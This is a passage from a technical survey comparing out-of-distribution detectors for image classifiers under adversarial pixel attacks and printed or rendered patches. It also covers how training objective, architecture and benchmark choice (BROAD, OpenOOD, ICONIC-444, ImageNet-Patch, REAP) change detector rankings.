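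The researchers attacked the images with 40-step PGD and with AutoAttack, a set of four attacks. For AutoAttack, they kept the version of each image that the network misclassified most confidently. Both methods could change each pixel by up to 5% of its full range, or about 13/255. The researchers ran each method against a ResNet-50 and against a ViT, then tested both networks on all four sets of attacked images. Testing a network on images made against the other one imitates an attacker who has no access to the network being attacked.

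BROAD has two detection tasks. In distribution shift detection, every altered image counts as abnormal, even if the classifier still labels it correctly. Error detection counts only harmful changes, so for attacks it compares images that the attack caused the classifier to mislabel with their clean originals. A patched stop sign that the classifier still calls a stop sign would count as abnormal in the first task but be left out of the second.

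These are AUROC figures for shift detection with the ViT. The Mahalanobis detector in the first row averages the distances from all layers with equal weights, so it needs no examples of attacks.

| Detector | New classes | All attacks | PGD against this ViT | PGD against the ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis, all layers | 89.17% | 85.64% | 78.49% | 80.06% |
| Mahalanobis, last layer | 97.38% | 74.75% | 78.54% | 68.59% |
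| ReAct | 95.47% | 60.71% | 29.99% | 64.09% |
| ViM | 95.76% | 56.85% | 26.72% | 61.36% |

ReAct and ViM detect new classes very well, but averaged over the four attacks, they score only slightly better than chance (50%). Both score far below 50% on PGD with full access to the ViT, and the other three attacks raise their averages. ReAct scored 73.5% on AutoAttack against the same ViT, but this attack was much less effective, since the ViT still classified about half the images correctly, compared with fewer than 1% under PGD.

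Some detectors still perform poorly when the failed attacks are left out. In error detection under the same PGD attack, AUROC was 81.0% for the all-layer Mahalanobis distance, 33.2% for ReAct and 29.5% for ViM. The Mahalanobis distance was worse at detecting the ViT's errors on clean photographs, where its AUROC was only 54.9%, compared with 89.2% for the maximum softmax probability.

The same scores failed under PGD in BROAD's ResNet-50 tests as in the tests by Lorenz and colleagues, but less severely. In BROAD, AUROC was 88.2% for the last-layer Mahalanobis distance, 39.4% for ViM, 33.0% for ReAct and 18.5% for the energy score. BROAD's pixel limit was about three times as large, which should have made the effect stronger. Differences in the attack's step size or in the training of the two ResNets may explain the discrepancy. BROAD's tables also list two conflicting accuracies for the ResNet-50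 under this attack, 39.3% and 2.2%.

The ranking of detection scores can reverse depending on whether the attacker has access to the classifier. PGD attacks made against the ViT lowered the ResNet-50's accuracy only from about 74% to 68%, so most of them failed. For those that succeeded, the last-layer Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 46.3%, compared with 71.9% for the maximum softmax probability. This is probably because an attack made against another model leaves the classifier less confident in its wrong answer than a direct attack does.

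Lorenz and colleagues expect attacks made without access to the classifier to be easier to detect than attacks made with it. In BROAD, this was true for the softmax score on the ResNet-50 but not for the Mahalanobis distance. This is a reason to use more than one score in a system that faces both kinds of attacker.

### Fitting a model to the scores

Guille-Escuret and colleagues combined existing scores without training on attacks. For each image, they collected several detector scores in a vector $v$ and estimated how common that combination is among clean images. They used a Gaussian mixture, which is a weighted sum of bell curves:

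$$p(v) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \pi_i\, \mathcal{N}(v;\, \mu_i, \Sigma_i)$$

Each component has a weight $\pi_i$, a mean $\mu_i$ and a covariance matrix $\Sigma_i$. The researchers used ten components and fitted them to the correctly classified images in a held-out set of 45,000. They excluded misclassified images because these often have unusual scores even though they are in-distribution. The detector flags an image if $p(v)$ is low.

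The mixture can correct for attacks that move a score in the opposite direction from the one a detector flags. The energy detector flags only low energy scores, but the mixture also treats extremely high ones as unusual. It can also detect values that are ordinary separately but rarely occur together.

Suppose two scores have mean 0, standard deviation 1 and a correlation of 0.6 among clean images. With a single Gaussian, the squared Mahalanobis distance in the space of scores determines the density, and a threshold of about 6 accepts 95% of clean images:

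| Image | Two scores | Squared distance |
|---|---|---|
| Both scores high, a common combination | (2, 2) | 5 |
| One high and one low, a rare combination | (2, −2) | 20 |
| One score extremely high | (6, 0) | 56 |

The model accepts the first image and flags the other two. The last one resembles an image whose logits an attack has pushed far too high.

Guille-Escuret and colleagues left out scores that were highly correlated on clean images, to avoid using the same information twice. Their combination for ResNets uses eight scores, including ReAct, ViM and two Mahalanobis distances. Under PGD with full access to the ResNet-50, six of the eight scores each had an AUROC below 50% on their own, but the combination reached 89.2%. That is only one point above the better of the two Mahalanobis distances, so most of the benefit may have come from those two scores.

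A faster version uses five scores, again including both Mahalanobis distances, but reached only 66.9% on the same attack. Adding bad scores to a good one can therefore make detection worse, even when the model could in principle recognise their extreme values. The faster version did better on borrowed PGD attacks that succeeded against the ResNet-50, reaching 79.1% compared with 71.9% for the softmax score.

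The main ensemble for the ViT averaged 84.4% over all five kinds of change, compared with 77.6% for the best single score. On attacks alone, the ensemble was three points behind the all-layer Mahalanobis distance. The paper reports an average gain of 4.04 points for the ResNet-50, but in its results a single score, SHE, was only 1.9 points behind the ensemble.

The ensemble for the ViT takes about 11.5 times as long as classifying the image, while the faster version adds about 25% to the classification time. Neither version was tested against an attacker trying to evade it. Guille-Escuret and colleagues accept that attacks aimed at a detector usually get past it, but argue that detectors still improve security by forcing attackers to design such attacks.

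### Driving images

A benchmark presented in April 2026 compared nine detectors on simulated and real driving images. Its abnormal images came from three weather effects and four adversarial attacks. Each detector used one of four methods: measuring distance in feature space, estimating probability density, testing how well a network could reconstruct the image, or using a generative adversarial network, which learns to produce realistic images.

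The distance-based detectors performed best overall and were the most consistent across datasets and kinds of change, with the density-based ones close behind. The other two families varied more, especially under attacks. These results support using distances outside ImageNet, but they provide little evidence about whether distance-based detectors beat ReAct or ViM on a road, because none of the four families uses a classifier's logits.

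An attack on a car's cameras does not necessarily produce unusual images, even when it disturbs the whole view. *AD$^2$* (2026) used CARLA, a driving simulator, to imitate three such attacks. Images from Poltergeist, which causes blur, were visibly separate from clean ones, but images from SNAL and ESIA overlapped with them.

### From altered pixels to printed patches

The attacked square in the ImageNet test is the closest of these experiments to a printed patch, but PGD optimised a new square for each photograph, using the exact pixels around it. A printed pattern stays the same in every frame, so it may not always drive the logits as high. If it raises them less, the energy score may be less misleading, but the overshoot that helps the Mahalanobis distance would also shrink.

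An attacker might benefit from this. In the two-feature example, a patch that moves a stop sign to $(8, 0)$ gives it the same energy score and distance as a typical speed-limit sign. Such an exact match is harder to achieve with real features, but an attack that stops at an ordinary level of confidence is still harder to detect with either kind of score.

An image with a patch that makes a classifier output "toaster" contains evidence for two classes, much like a photograph of a real toaster beside a banana. On BROAD's photographs of several objects, the all-layer Mahalanobis distance with the ViT had an AUROC of 26.1%, so it usually rated them as more normal than ordinary ImageNet photographs. The maximum softmax probability had an AUROC of 71.9%. An optimised patch may leave traces that a real toaster does not, but evidence for a second object will not necessarily increase the Mahalanobis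 distance.

Outdoor light may cause false alarms. The same Mahalanobis detector had an AUROC of 86.3% on strongly brightened photographs, about as high as its average on attacks, even though the ViT still classified 76% of these photographs correctly. If a threshold low enough to catch patches also rejects signs in bright sunlight, the operator will have to raise it and miss more attacks.

*The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2026) found cases where coloured marks were easier to detect when their colour was similar to the part of the image that mattered to the classifier. Its tests used product photographs, and the marks were not designed to fool a classifier. In one comparison, switching from a similar colour to a different one lowered AUROC from 80.0% to 52.4% for the Mahalanobis distance and from 83.7% to 62.1% for KNN. ReAct and ViM hardly changed, at about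 73% and 66%. Because printers alter colours, a printed patch could get a different distance score from its digital original even if it fools the classifier equally well.

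## How training objective and architecture change the results

In the tests by Lorenz and colleagues, the Mahalanobis distance detected a visible attacked square much better with one network than with another, but the networks differed in both size and training data, so it is unclear what caused the change. A closer comparison comes from Müller and Hein, who tested two ResNet-50 networks that both classify ImageNet photographs. One of them was trained with supervised contrastive learning, which rewards a network for giving images of the same class similar features. The table shows FPR95, averaged over five sets of unfamiliar images:

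| Detector | ResNet-50 | ResNet-50, contrastive |
|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 99.4% | 42.1% |
| KNN | 67.8% | 47.0% |
| ViM | 53.1% | 72.0% |
| Mahalanobis | 49.5% | 95.5% |
| Mahalanobis, features scaled to length one | 52.0% | 44.5% |

Of the sixteen detectors in the full comparison, the plain Mahalanobis distance was the best on the first network and the worst on the second. ReAct was the worst on the first and third best on the second. Their averages over both networks are close, at 72.5% and 70.8%, although the two detectors are about 50 points apart on each network. The effect of the detector therefore depends on the network, which statisticians call an interaction.

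This pair is an extreme case, and the two networks may differ in more than the training objective. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) measured the interaction more systematically. It tested 21 post-hoc detectors with 56 ResNet-50 networks, all trained on ImageNet but with different recipes, on eight sets of unfamiliar images. The kind of unfamiliar image accounted for 34% of the variance in AUROC and the pairing of network and detector for 21%, far more than the network or the detector alone. Without the near-OOD sets, which were hard for every detector, the pairing's share rose to 33%.

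A detector's ranking therefore depends largely on the network it is paired with, though some detectors still do better on average than others. SCALE, which rescales activations, had the best average rank, but this was only 5.15 out of 21, so several other detectors beat it on many networks.

### How each objective arranges the features

Cross-entropy, the usual training loss, depends on the features only through the logits. Suppose two stop signs have features $(10, 3)$ and $(10, -3)$, and only the first feature affects the logits. Both signs have the same loss, so minimizing it does not directly bring their features closer together. Lengthening the feature vector of a correctly classified image usually lowers its loss slightly, and the loss does not require all feature vectors to have the same length.

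Supervised contrastive training compares images with each other. A small additional network, the projection head, turns each image's features into a shorter vector $v_i$ of length one. If $P(i)$ is the set of other images in the batch with the same class as image $i$, the loss for that image is

$$L_i = -\frac{1}{|P(i)|}\sum_{p \in P(i)} \log \frac{e^{v_i \cdot v_p/\tau}}{\sum_{a \neq i} e^{v_i \cdot v_a/\tau}}$$

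The product $v_i \cdot v_p$ is 1 when two vectors point the same way, and $\tau$ is a constant, often 0.1. If the projection head only scaled the two stop signs' vectors to length one, their product would be 0.83. Raising it to 1 would make the numerator about five times as large. Removing variation in the second feature therefore lowers this loss, whereas training with cross-entropy leaves that variation in place. A sticker that disturbs the second feature should then stand out more, because clean signs vary less in that feature.

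Self-supervised contrastive training can use the same formula without labels. An image's only match is another altered copy of it, such as a different crop, and all other images count as non-matches, including other stop signs. This encourages the network to keep details that distinguish one stop sign from another, and classes need not form tight groups. Traces of a sticker could therefore be preserved, but clean signs also vary more, which can make those traces harder to detect. If the altered copies differ in colour, the network learns to ignore colour, perhaps including the colour of a sticker or a projected light.

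The objective also limits which detectors work without further training. ReAct and ViM need logits, so a self-supervised network needs a classification layer first. KNN needs neither logits nor labels.

### Contrastive training with nearest neighbours

Sun and colleagues tested their KNN score on networks trained with cross-entropy and on networks trained with the supervised contrastive loss. On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, contrastive training lowered average FPR95 from 29.2% to 11.1%. These are the figures for a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, with the Mahalanobis distance for comparison:

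| Unfamiliar images | KNN: cross-entropy, contrastive | Mahalanobis: cross-entropy, contrastive |
|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist (species) | 59.8%, 30.2% | 97.0%, 57.2% |
| SUN (scenes) | 68.9%, 49.0% | 98.5%, 78.2% |
| Places (scenes) | 78.2%, 59.2% | 98.4%, 81.2% |
| Textures | 10.9%, 15.6% | 55.8%, 36.4% |
| Average | 54.7%, 38.5% | 87.4%, 63.2% |

Sun and colleagues attribute the improvement to more compact and clearly separated classes, which are visible in a two-dimensional plot of the features. Some of the improvement may come from longer training, because on CIFAR-10 the contrastive network trained for 500 epochs and the cross-entropy network for 100.

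With contrastive training, KNN got slightly worse on textures, the images most like a printed pattern. But on CIFAR-10 it improved on textures as well, from 26.7% to 8.1%, so it's hard to say how contrastive training would affect patch detection.

The Mahalanobis distance improved with contrastive training in this table but became almost useless in Müller and Hein's comparison. The results probably differ because SSD+, the contrastive version in this table, scales the features to length one. Müller and Hein also found good results on their contrastive network when they used the same scaling.

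Sun and colleagues also ran a rare test of an isolation forest on a classifier's features. With the contrastive CIFAR-10 network, the forest accepted 65.5% of unfamiliar images at the usual threshold, compared with 40.1% for LOF and 11.1% for KNN. This fits the expectation that random cuts work poorly on 512 features. They did not test the forest on the cross-entropy network, so the effect of the training objective on this detector is unknown.

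### Feature length and the Gaussian fit

Scaling matters so much because the Gaussian model behind the Mahalanobis distance makes a strict prediction about length. For a class with mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$, the squared length of a feature vector has the following average and variance:

$$\mathbb{E}\lVert z\rVert^2 = \text{tr}(\Sigma) + \lVert\mu\rVert^2, \qquad \text{Var}\,\lVert z\rVert^2 = \sum_i (2\lambda_i^2 + 4\mu_i^2\lambda_i)$$

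Here $\lambda_i$ are the variances along the principal directions of $\Sigma$, and $\mu_i$ are the components of the mean along them. For 1,024 independent features with mean 0 and variance 1, the squared length averages 1,024 with a standard deviation of 45, so about 95% of the vectors have lengths between 30.6 and 33.4.

In a SwinV2 transformer, the excess variation that Müller and Hein found occurs both between and within classes. The amount depends on training. A ViT trained with AugReg, a carefully chosen mix of image alterations and regularisation, had feature lengths close to the prediction, while other ViTs with the same architecture did not. Müller and Hein also scored how far the variances of individual classes depart from the shared covariance, and found 0.26 for SwinV2 and 0.05 for the AugReg network. Scaling the features lowered SwinV2's score to 0.12 and left the AugReg network's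 unchanged.

Short feature vectors cause the most trouble because an unusual direction adds little to their distance from clean images. Suppose clean images have features of length 40, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 2 along some direction. If an unfamiliar image also has features of length 40, and its component along that direction is a tenth of its length, the component is 4 and adds $(4/2)^2 = 4$ to the squared distance. If the same image had features of length 10, the component would be 1 and would add only 0.25. After scaling to unit length, the component is 0.1 in both cases and the standard deviation for clean images is 0.05, so both add 4.

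Plain black or single-coloured images often produce short feature vectors. A camera with tape over its lens would produce a similar image. Across 17 types of simple synthetic image, a detector using Mahalanobis distance accepted at least 10% of the images as in-distribution for 10 types with SwinV2 and for 14 with a CLIP-based ViT. With scaled features, it accepted less than 10% of the images of every type for both networks.

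Across 44 ImageNet networks, scaling reduced the average FPR95 of the Mahalanobis distance from 42.5% to 34.9%. For SwinV2, it fell from 41.6% to 26.7%. Only three networks got worse. Two of them were trained with AugReg and already had well-behaved feature lengths.

Scaling may make strong attacks harder to detect, though. Müller and Hein lengthened the feature vectors of unfamiliar images and found that the unscaled distance detected them better than the scaled distance. They didn't test attacks, but an attack that overshoots the wrong class can also lengthen the feature vector, and the scaled distance would miss the extra length, just as KNN does. A system could use both kinds of evidence by combining the scaled distance with a separate alarm for unusually long vectors.

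### Recipes that make classifiers more accurate

Krumpl and colleagues found that more accurate classifiers detected unfamiliar images better only up to 76.2% accuracy, the level of the original ResNet-50 recipe. Many of the networks below that level had undergone adversarial training, which lowers accuracy. Above it, detection became slightly worse on average as accuracy rose. The decline was pronounced for ReAct and almost absent for GRAM, which uses statistics from many layers. Many researchers have assumed that detection improves with accuracy, the measure developers usually use to choose a training recipe.

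Xiong, Xu and Yao (2025), in *Diagnosing Pretrained Models for Out-of-distribution Detection*, report a similar problem in torchvision, a widely used software library, where the newer versions of the networks are more accurate but considerably worse at OOD detection. This affects anyone who downloads the latest version of a classifier and adds a detector tested on the old one.

Newer training recipes often include MixUp, which blends two training images and their labels, and CutMix, which pastes a rectangle from one image into another. Krumpl and colleagues found that such methods leave fewer features active and narrow the range of the top logits, which makes familiar and unfamiliar images harder to tell apart. These recipes also change the size of individual activations, which ReAct depends on. For networks trained with newer recipes, the researchers recommend detectors based on distances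 or feature statistics, such as KNN, GRAM and the relative Mahalanobis distance.

Experiments on smaller images give a different picture of MixUp. Szyc (2022), in *Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Learning in Computer Vision*, trained ResNet-101 networks on CIFAR-10 with 21 augmentation settings. These are some of the AUROC figures for detecting CIFAR-100 images:

| Augmentation | Mahalanobis | Maximum softmax probability |
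|---|---|---|
| None | 78.2% | 68.9% |
| Cropping and padding | 92.7% | 84.3% |
| CutMix | 85.9% | 82.0% |
| MixUp | 88.1% | 90.9% |

MixUp improved both scores, and with it the softmax probability was the better of the two. The disagreement with Krumpl and colleagues may come from differences in the data, the networks or the baseline, since Szyc's network was only 75% accurate without augmentation.

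CutMix matters especially for patch detection because it makes pasted rectangles a normal part of the training data. Szyc covered about 14% of each test image with an emoticon, a harmless digital counterpart to a sticker. The ResNet-101 trained without augmentation classified 55% of these images correctly, compared with 87% for the one trained with CutMix. The CutMix classifier had learned to disregard the pasted object, which is useful in itself. But if its features respond less to pasted objects, a detector that uses those features may also miss an adversarial patch that still fools the classifier, though Szyc did not measure this.

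### Architecture is hard to separate from training

Some detectors depend on the network much more than others. Across Müller and Hein's 44 networks, FPR95 ranged from 22% to almost 100% for ReAct, from 26% to 78% for KNN and from 18% to 72% for ViM. The scaled Mahalanobis distance varied least among the detectors discussed here, from 18% to 53%.

These ranges combine the effects of architecture, size, training data and recipe. The next table compares four transformers of the same size and essentially the same architecture. ImageNet-21K is the larger version of ImageNet. The figures are FPR95 averages over five sets of unfamiliar images, with the Mahalanobis distance unscaled:

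| Training | ReAct | KNN | ViM | Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AugReg with ImageNet-21K | 36.0% | 54.3% | 26.9% | 25.7% |
| Later AugReg version with ImageNet-21K | 41.1% | 47.5% | 53.9% | 54.2% |
| AugReg with ImageNet only | 56.2% | 65.5% | 63.4% | 49.6% |
| DeiT III with ImageNet only | 88.4% | 66.1% | 44.7% | 51.5% |

The Mahalanobis distance is best on the first and third networks, ReAct on the second and ViM on the fourth. Knowing that a classifier is a ViT is therefore not enough to choose a detector. Training may also partly explain the differences between the ResNet-50 and the ViT in BROAD, and between VGG16 and ViT features on unseen patches.

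Which network works better also depends on the kind of image. When Sun and colleagues used KNN with a ViT, the detector accepted 7% of the species photographs as normal, compared with 60% for the cross-entropy ResNet-50. For textures, it accepted 40% with the ViT and 11% with the ResNet. ImageNet-trained convolutional networks are known to rely heavily on texture, which might make their features more sensitive to an unfamiliar printed pattern. However, the ViT was fine-tuned, so its earlier training could also explain the difference.

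### Following an image through the layers

All these comparisons use features from near the end of the network. A study from July 2026 also uses the route by which an image gets there. De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues (2026), in *Representation Trajectories Matters*, compute the average features of each class at every layer, which they call the class route. For a test image, they take the route of the class that its final features suggest and subtract it at each layer. This leaves a residual $r_l$ at layer $l$. A small network trained on in-distribution images predicts each residual from the one before it, and the detector adds up the errors:

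$$D(x) = \sum_{l}\sum_{d} \frac{(r_{l+1,d} - \hat r_{l+1,d})^2}{\sigma_{l,d}^2}$$

Here $\hat r$ is the prediction, $d$ runs over the features, and $\sigma_{l,d}^2$ is the usual squared error on in-distribution images.

This could help detect a patch that leaves the final features looking normal. Suppose a network has one feature per layer. Speed-limit signs average 4 at the first layer and 8 at the second, stop signs average 0 at both, and residuals normally double between the layers. A stickered stop sign might have a value of 0 at the first layer and 8 at the second. Because its final value matches the speed-limit average, the detector measures its residuals from the speed-limit averages at both layers. The first residual is −4, so the predicted second residual is −8, but the actual one is 0. With $\sigma = 1$, the error score is 64, while a distance measured at the second layer would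 be zero.

De la Jara and colleagues tested the method on natural shifts, without attacks. They added the new evidence to existing scores with a fixed weight of 0.3, after removing the part that the existing score already predicts. Across 38 networks and four benchmarks, average FPR95 fell by 4.3 points for the scaled Mahalanobis distance and by 8.8 points for KNN. The improvement was larger for images very different from the training data than for similar ones, so detection of a small patch on a familiar object may improve less than these averages suggest.

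The size of the improvement depended on the network and the score. With KNN, FPR95 fell by 21 points for a DeiT III transformer and by 10 points for an AugReg ViT, although both have 12 layers of the same type. For a Swin transformer, KNN got slightly worse, while a Mahalanobis score that already pools several layers improved by 3.3 points. ResNet-50 improved on every benchmark with every score. Its gain with the relative Mahalanobis distance was 17 points, whereas ConvNeXt, another convolutional network, gained less than 5. No family of networks consistently benefited most. De la Jara and colleagues caution that these networks also differ in training and scale, so the comparison does not show that architecture caused the differences.

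### Two almost identical networks

Even fixing the architecture, the data and the loss does not fix the ranking. Szyc trained two ResNet-101 networks on CIFAR-10 with the same augmentation and the same cross-entropy loss. Network A trained for 300 passes through the data and network B for 100, with different schedules for reducing the learning rate. Their accuracies were 94.79% and 94.65%. The table shows AUROC:

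| Unfamiliar images | Mahalanobis: A, B | Maximum softmax probability: A, B |
|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | 93.9%, 89.3% | 88.9%, 91.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 91.2%, 85.9% | 84.7%, 87.8% |
| Random noise | 95.0%, 100% | 91.4%, 97.6% |

On both SVHN and CIFAR-100, the Mahalanobis distance works better than the softmax probability with network A but worse with network B. A researcher who had trained only one of these networks could have concluded that either detector was better, depending on the network. At the threshold that accepts 95% of clean images, the softmax detector caught 38% of the noise images with network A and 87% with network B.

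Szyc also saved copies of another ResNet-101 after every ten passes through the training data. After 90 passes, a detector based on the largest logit beat the Mahalanobis distance on both SVHN and CIFAR-100. After 130 passes, the order had reversed, although the classifier's accuracy had hardly changed. A team that updates its classifier should therefore test the detector again, even if the new version classifies clean images equally well.

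This is strong evidence that rankings can change, but it does not show how often they do, because networks A and B are only one pair and their training schedules were deliberately different. Measuring ordinary variation would require training many networks with the same settings and different random starting weights.

### The experiment that is missing

None of these studies compares isolation forests, distance scores, ReAct and ViM under physical perturbations while varying both the training objective and the architecture. Krumpl and colleagues come closest in controlling training, but they used one main architecture and did not test isolation forests or physical attacks.

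A suitable experiment could train a ResNet-50 and a ViT of similar size with each of the three objectives: cross-entropy, supervised contrastive and self-supervised. Training each combination five times would give 30 networks. All should use the same training images and, as far as possible, the same augmentation and amount of compute. The supervised contrastive and self-supervised networks would then get a classification layer trained in the same way, so that ReAct and ViM could run on every network.

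The researchers would print patches, attach them to real objects and photograph them at several distances and angles and in different light. They would need one set of patches shared by all networks, so that every detector receives the same photographs, and another set optimised for each network. Shared patches may fool only some networks, so without the second set, a network that is hard to fool could look easy to protect. The researchers would also photograph the same objects with harmless printed patterns to test whether a detector responds to the attack or to any unfamiliar sticker.

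Each detector's threshold should come from separate clean photographs taken with the same camera. The main result would be the share of patched objects that the classifier gets wrong and the detector accepts, along with the false-alarm rates on clean objects and on objects with harmless stickers. Frames of the same object are not independent, so the analysis should treat each pair of object and patch as one unit.

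If KNN beat ReAct for both architectures and all three objectives, an operator could reasonably expect the same with a similar new classifier. If their ranking changed with the objective but stayed the same across the five runs, the operator would need to know how the classifier was trained. If the ranking often changed between runs, each trained network would need its own test with printed patches.

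## How detection of physical attacks is benchmarked

Printing and photographing patches for every network is slow and expensive, so most researchers use cheaper tests. Benchmarks vary in realism, and the least realistic use pixel noise, as in BROAD and most of the tests by Lorenz and colleagues. ImageNet-Patch, by Pintor and colleagues, is more realistic and uses a program to paste patches onto photographs. *REAP* (Hingun, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2022) also adds patches by computer but matches them to the angle and lighting of each scene. For *APRICOT* (2019), Braunegg, Chakraborty and colleagues printed patches and had volunteers photograph them in public places. The most realistic tests use video from a moving camera. *Detection of Adversarial Physical Attacks in Time-Series Image Data* (Kaur, Kantaros and colleagues, 2023) uses such video to test detectors on real traffic signs.

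| Attack | Source | Test material | Network under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel noise | Guille-Escuret and colleagues | Four sets of attacked ImageNet photographs | Image classifiers |
| Pasted patch | Pintor and colleagues | 50,000 images with 10 patches | Image classifiers |
| Rendered patch | Hingun and colleagues | 14,651 road signs | Object detectors |
| Photographed print | Braunegg and colleagues | 1,011 photographs of 60 patches | Object detectors |
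| Video | Kaur and colleagues | Clips of three types of road sign | Image classifiers |

REAP, APRICOT and Zheng and colleagues' re-evaluation of patch defences concern object detectors, not whole-image classifiers. An attack on an object detector can succeed by hiding an object or by causing a false detection. These studies provide good evidence about how printing, distance and light affect patches, but only indirect evidence about a classifier's anomaly scores.

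More realistic tests are less flexible. A researcher can redesign a pasted or rendered patch for each new classifier and detector, but the patches in a collection of photographs are fixed.

### Benchmarks without attacks

OpenOOD, from which Lorenz and colleagues took the sixteen detectors they tested, contains no attacks. In *OpenOOD v1.5*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2024) compare 40 methods under a single protocol. They had looked at more than 100 papers and found little consistency in the choice of test images. Some researchers had tuned their detectors on the same images they used for the final test.

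For ImageNet, the protocol uses 45,000 normal test images and two groups of abnormal ones. The near-OOD group contains objects from classes outside ImageNet's 1,000, and the far-OOD group contains species, textures and various other images. The researchers assigned datasets to these groups by how difficult they were for existing detectors. They tune each detector on a separate set of normal and abnormal images, and the abnormal ones come from classes that do not appear in the test.

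A second version, called full-spectrum detection, adds blurred, noisy and stylised pictures of known classes and counts them as normal. With these included, near-OOD AUROC for the maximum softmax probability falls from 76.0% to 60.8%. Most detectors lose more than 10 points, so they probably also raise many false alarms in rain or poor light.

The benchmark does not settle whether a patched stop sign is OOD. Zhang and colleagues define a distribution as OOD if almost all of it lies where normal data almost never occur, and photographs of patched signs would probably meet that definition. But the full-spectrum test would count the sign as normal. The researchers acknowledge that attacks can easily compromise existing detectors, but the benchmark does not measure this.

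*ICONIC-444* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) is a benchmark based on industrial sorting. A prototype sorting machine photographed falling objects against a blue background, producing 3.1 million images in 444 classes, mostly food. In one task, the classifier has to distinguish 12 kinds of wheat. The abnormal inputs come in four groups: other foods (near), objects such as glass and stones (far), pictures from unrelated datasets (extreme), and 25 types of synthetic image that imitate problems such as camera failures.

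Detectors rank differently on ICONIC-444 than on OpenOOD. The table shows AUROC. The OpenOOD figures are for one ResNet-50 on ImageNet, while the ICONIC-444 figures are averages over two smaller networks and four tasks.

| Detector | OpenOOD: near, far | ICONIC-444: near, far |
|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 77.4%, 93.7% | 81.0%, 87.4% |
| ViM | 72.1%, 92.7% | 85.5%, 93.6% |
| KNN | 71.1%, 90.2% | 84.3%, 92.5% |
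| Mahalanobis | 55.4%, 74.3% | 82.3%, 87.8% |
| Maximum softmax probability | 76.0%, 85.2% | 79.9%, 85.9% |

ReAct performs best of these five on OpenOOD but worse than ViM, KNN and the Mahalanobis distance on ICONIC-444. Krumpl and colleagues attribute this to the controlled images, which give the features of each class a more regular shape. A classifier of cropped road signs might benefit in the same way, although light varies far more outdoors than inside a sorting machine.

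They also argue that rejecting 5% of good items is typically unacceptable in practice, and propose FPR99, which sets the threshold to accept 99% of normal images. Despite an AUROC of 93.6% on the far group, ViM accepts 32% of those objects at the 95% threshold and 57% at the 99% threshold. Measuring FPR99 takes a lot of data, because with 500 clean photographs, the five most unusual ones determine the threshold.

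ICONIC-444 has no adversarial patches, but it includes some food that was drilled, broken, burned or painted, and pieces of pasta marked with small coloured dots. In the largest task, these altered items count as near-OOD. Separate results for them would show how detectors respond to small marks that were not designed to fool a classifier.

### Pasted patches that often fail

Pintor and colleagues wanted patches that other researchers could reuse without designing their own. They optimised each patch $\delta$ on 20 photographs and three networks at once, by minimising

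$$\mathbb{E}_{A}\left[\sum_{m=1}^{3}\sum_{j=1}^{20} L(x_j \oplus A\delta,\; y_t;\; \theta_m)\right]$$

Here $L$ is the classification loss for the attacker's class $y_t$, $\theta_m$ stands for the weights of network $m$, and $\oplus$ means pasting the patch onto photograph $x_j$. The random transformation $A$ rotates the patch by up to 22.5 degrees and shifts it by up to 68 pixels, so that the patch doesn't depend on exact placement. Each patch is 50 pixels wide and covers about 5% of the photograph. The team made ten patches for ten target classes and pasted each onto 5,000 ImageNet photographs.

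To use the dataset, a researcher runs a classifier on the patched images and records how often it is still correct and how often it outputs the attacker's target class. The first two networks in the table are among the three used to design the patches.

| Network | Accuracy without patches | Accuracy with patches | Attacker's class |
|---|---|---|---|
| SqueezeNet | 58.0% | 9.4% | 61.0% |
| ResNet-18 | 69.7% | 28.9% | 43.1% |
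| GoogLeNet | 69.7% | 46.9% | 9.0% |
| MobileNet | 73.7% | 54.1% | 1.7% |
| ResNet-50 with adversarial training | 64.1% | 48.6% | 0.3% |

On MobileNet, the patches lower accuracy by almost 20 points but rarely produce the intended class. Most of the added errors must therefore be other wrong labels, and some may occur simply because the patch covers part of the object. More than half of the patched images still get the correct label.

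Including failed attacks, as Kumar and Agarwal did, can bias a test of a detector in either direction. A failed attack may leave the classifier unsure, which makes the attack easier to detect from the softmax probability. It may also shift the features less than a successful one would, which makes it harder to detect by distance.

Pintor and colleagues also pasted random patches onto the photographs as a control. The correlation between accuracy on clean images and accuracy on patched images was 0.99 for random patches and 0.85 for optimised ones. The same control would show whether an OOD detector responds to optimised patches specifically or to any pasted patch.

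They describe the dataset as a quick first check, since patches optimised against the classifier under test would measure its robustness more accurately.

### Matching the patch to the scene

A pasted patch usually keeps its original colours even if the photograph was taken at dusk. Hingun and colleagues corrected this for real road signs in street photographs from around the world. They mark four points on each sign (three on triangular ones) and use them to tilt and stretch the patch to fit. They then adjust its brightness and contrast with

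$$P' = \alpha P + \beta$$

where $P$ is a pixel value of the patch, $\beta$ is the 20th percentile of the pixel values on the sign, and $\alpha$ is the difference between the 80th and the 20th percentiles. On a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), a sign in shadow might have percentiles of 0.1 and 0.4. A white patch pixel then becomes 0.4 and a black one 0.1, so the patch has much less contrast than its digital original.

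To check the method, the team photographed 44 pairs of real signs with and without a printed patch. Full perspective correction placed the patch's corners with about a third less error than shifting and scaling alone.

They then compared this realistic test with a simple simulation, which places one clean drawing of each sign on street photographs and rotates it by up to 15 degrees. An attack counts as successful if the object detector had found the sign and now misses or mislabels it. These are success rates for patches of 10 by 10 inches:

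| Object detector | Simple simulation | Realistic rendering |
|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 73.1% | 39.2% |
| YOLOF | 88.6% | 38.9% |
| DINO | 56.9% | 28.0% |
| Faster R-CNN with adversarial training | 43.9% | 5.1% |

The simulation exaggerates the threat and doesn't reliably predict which types of sign are most vulnerable. Lighting matters more than perspective. Without the lighting correction, the success rate rose by 23 points for YOLOF and 14 for Faster R-CNN.

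The comparison does not isolate the effect of the test images, because the team also designed the patches for the simple test on simple drawings. Patches can still be harmful, since attacks with two 10-by-20-inch patches succeeded against the three ordinary networks on 82% to 86% of realistic signs. Hingun and colleagues call for more research before anyone relies on the strong results for adversarial training.

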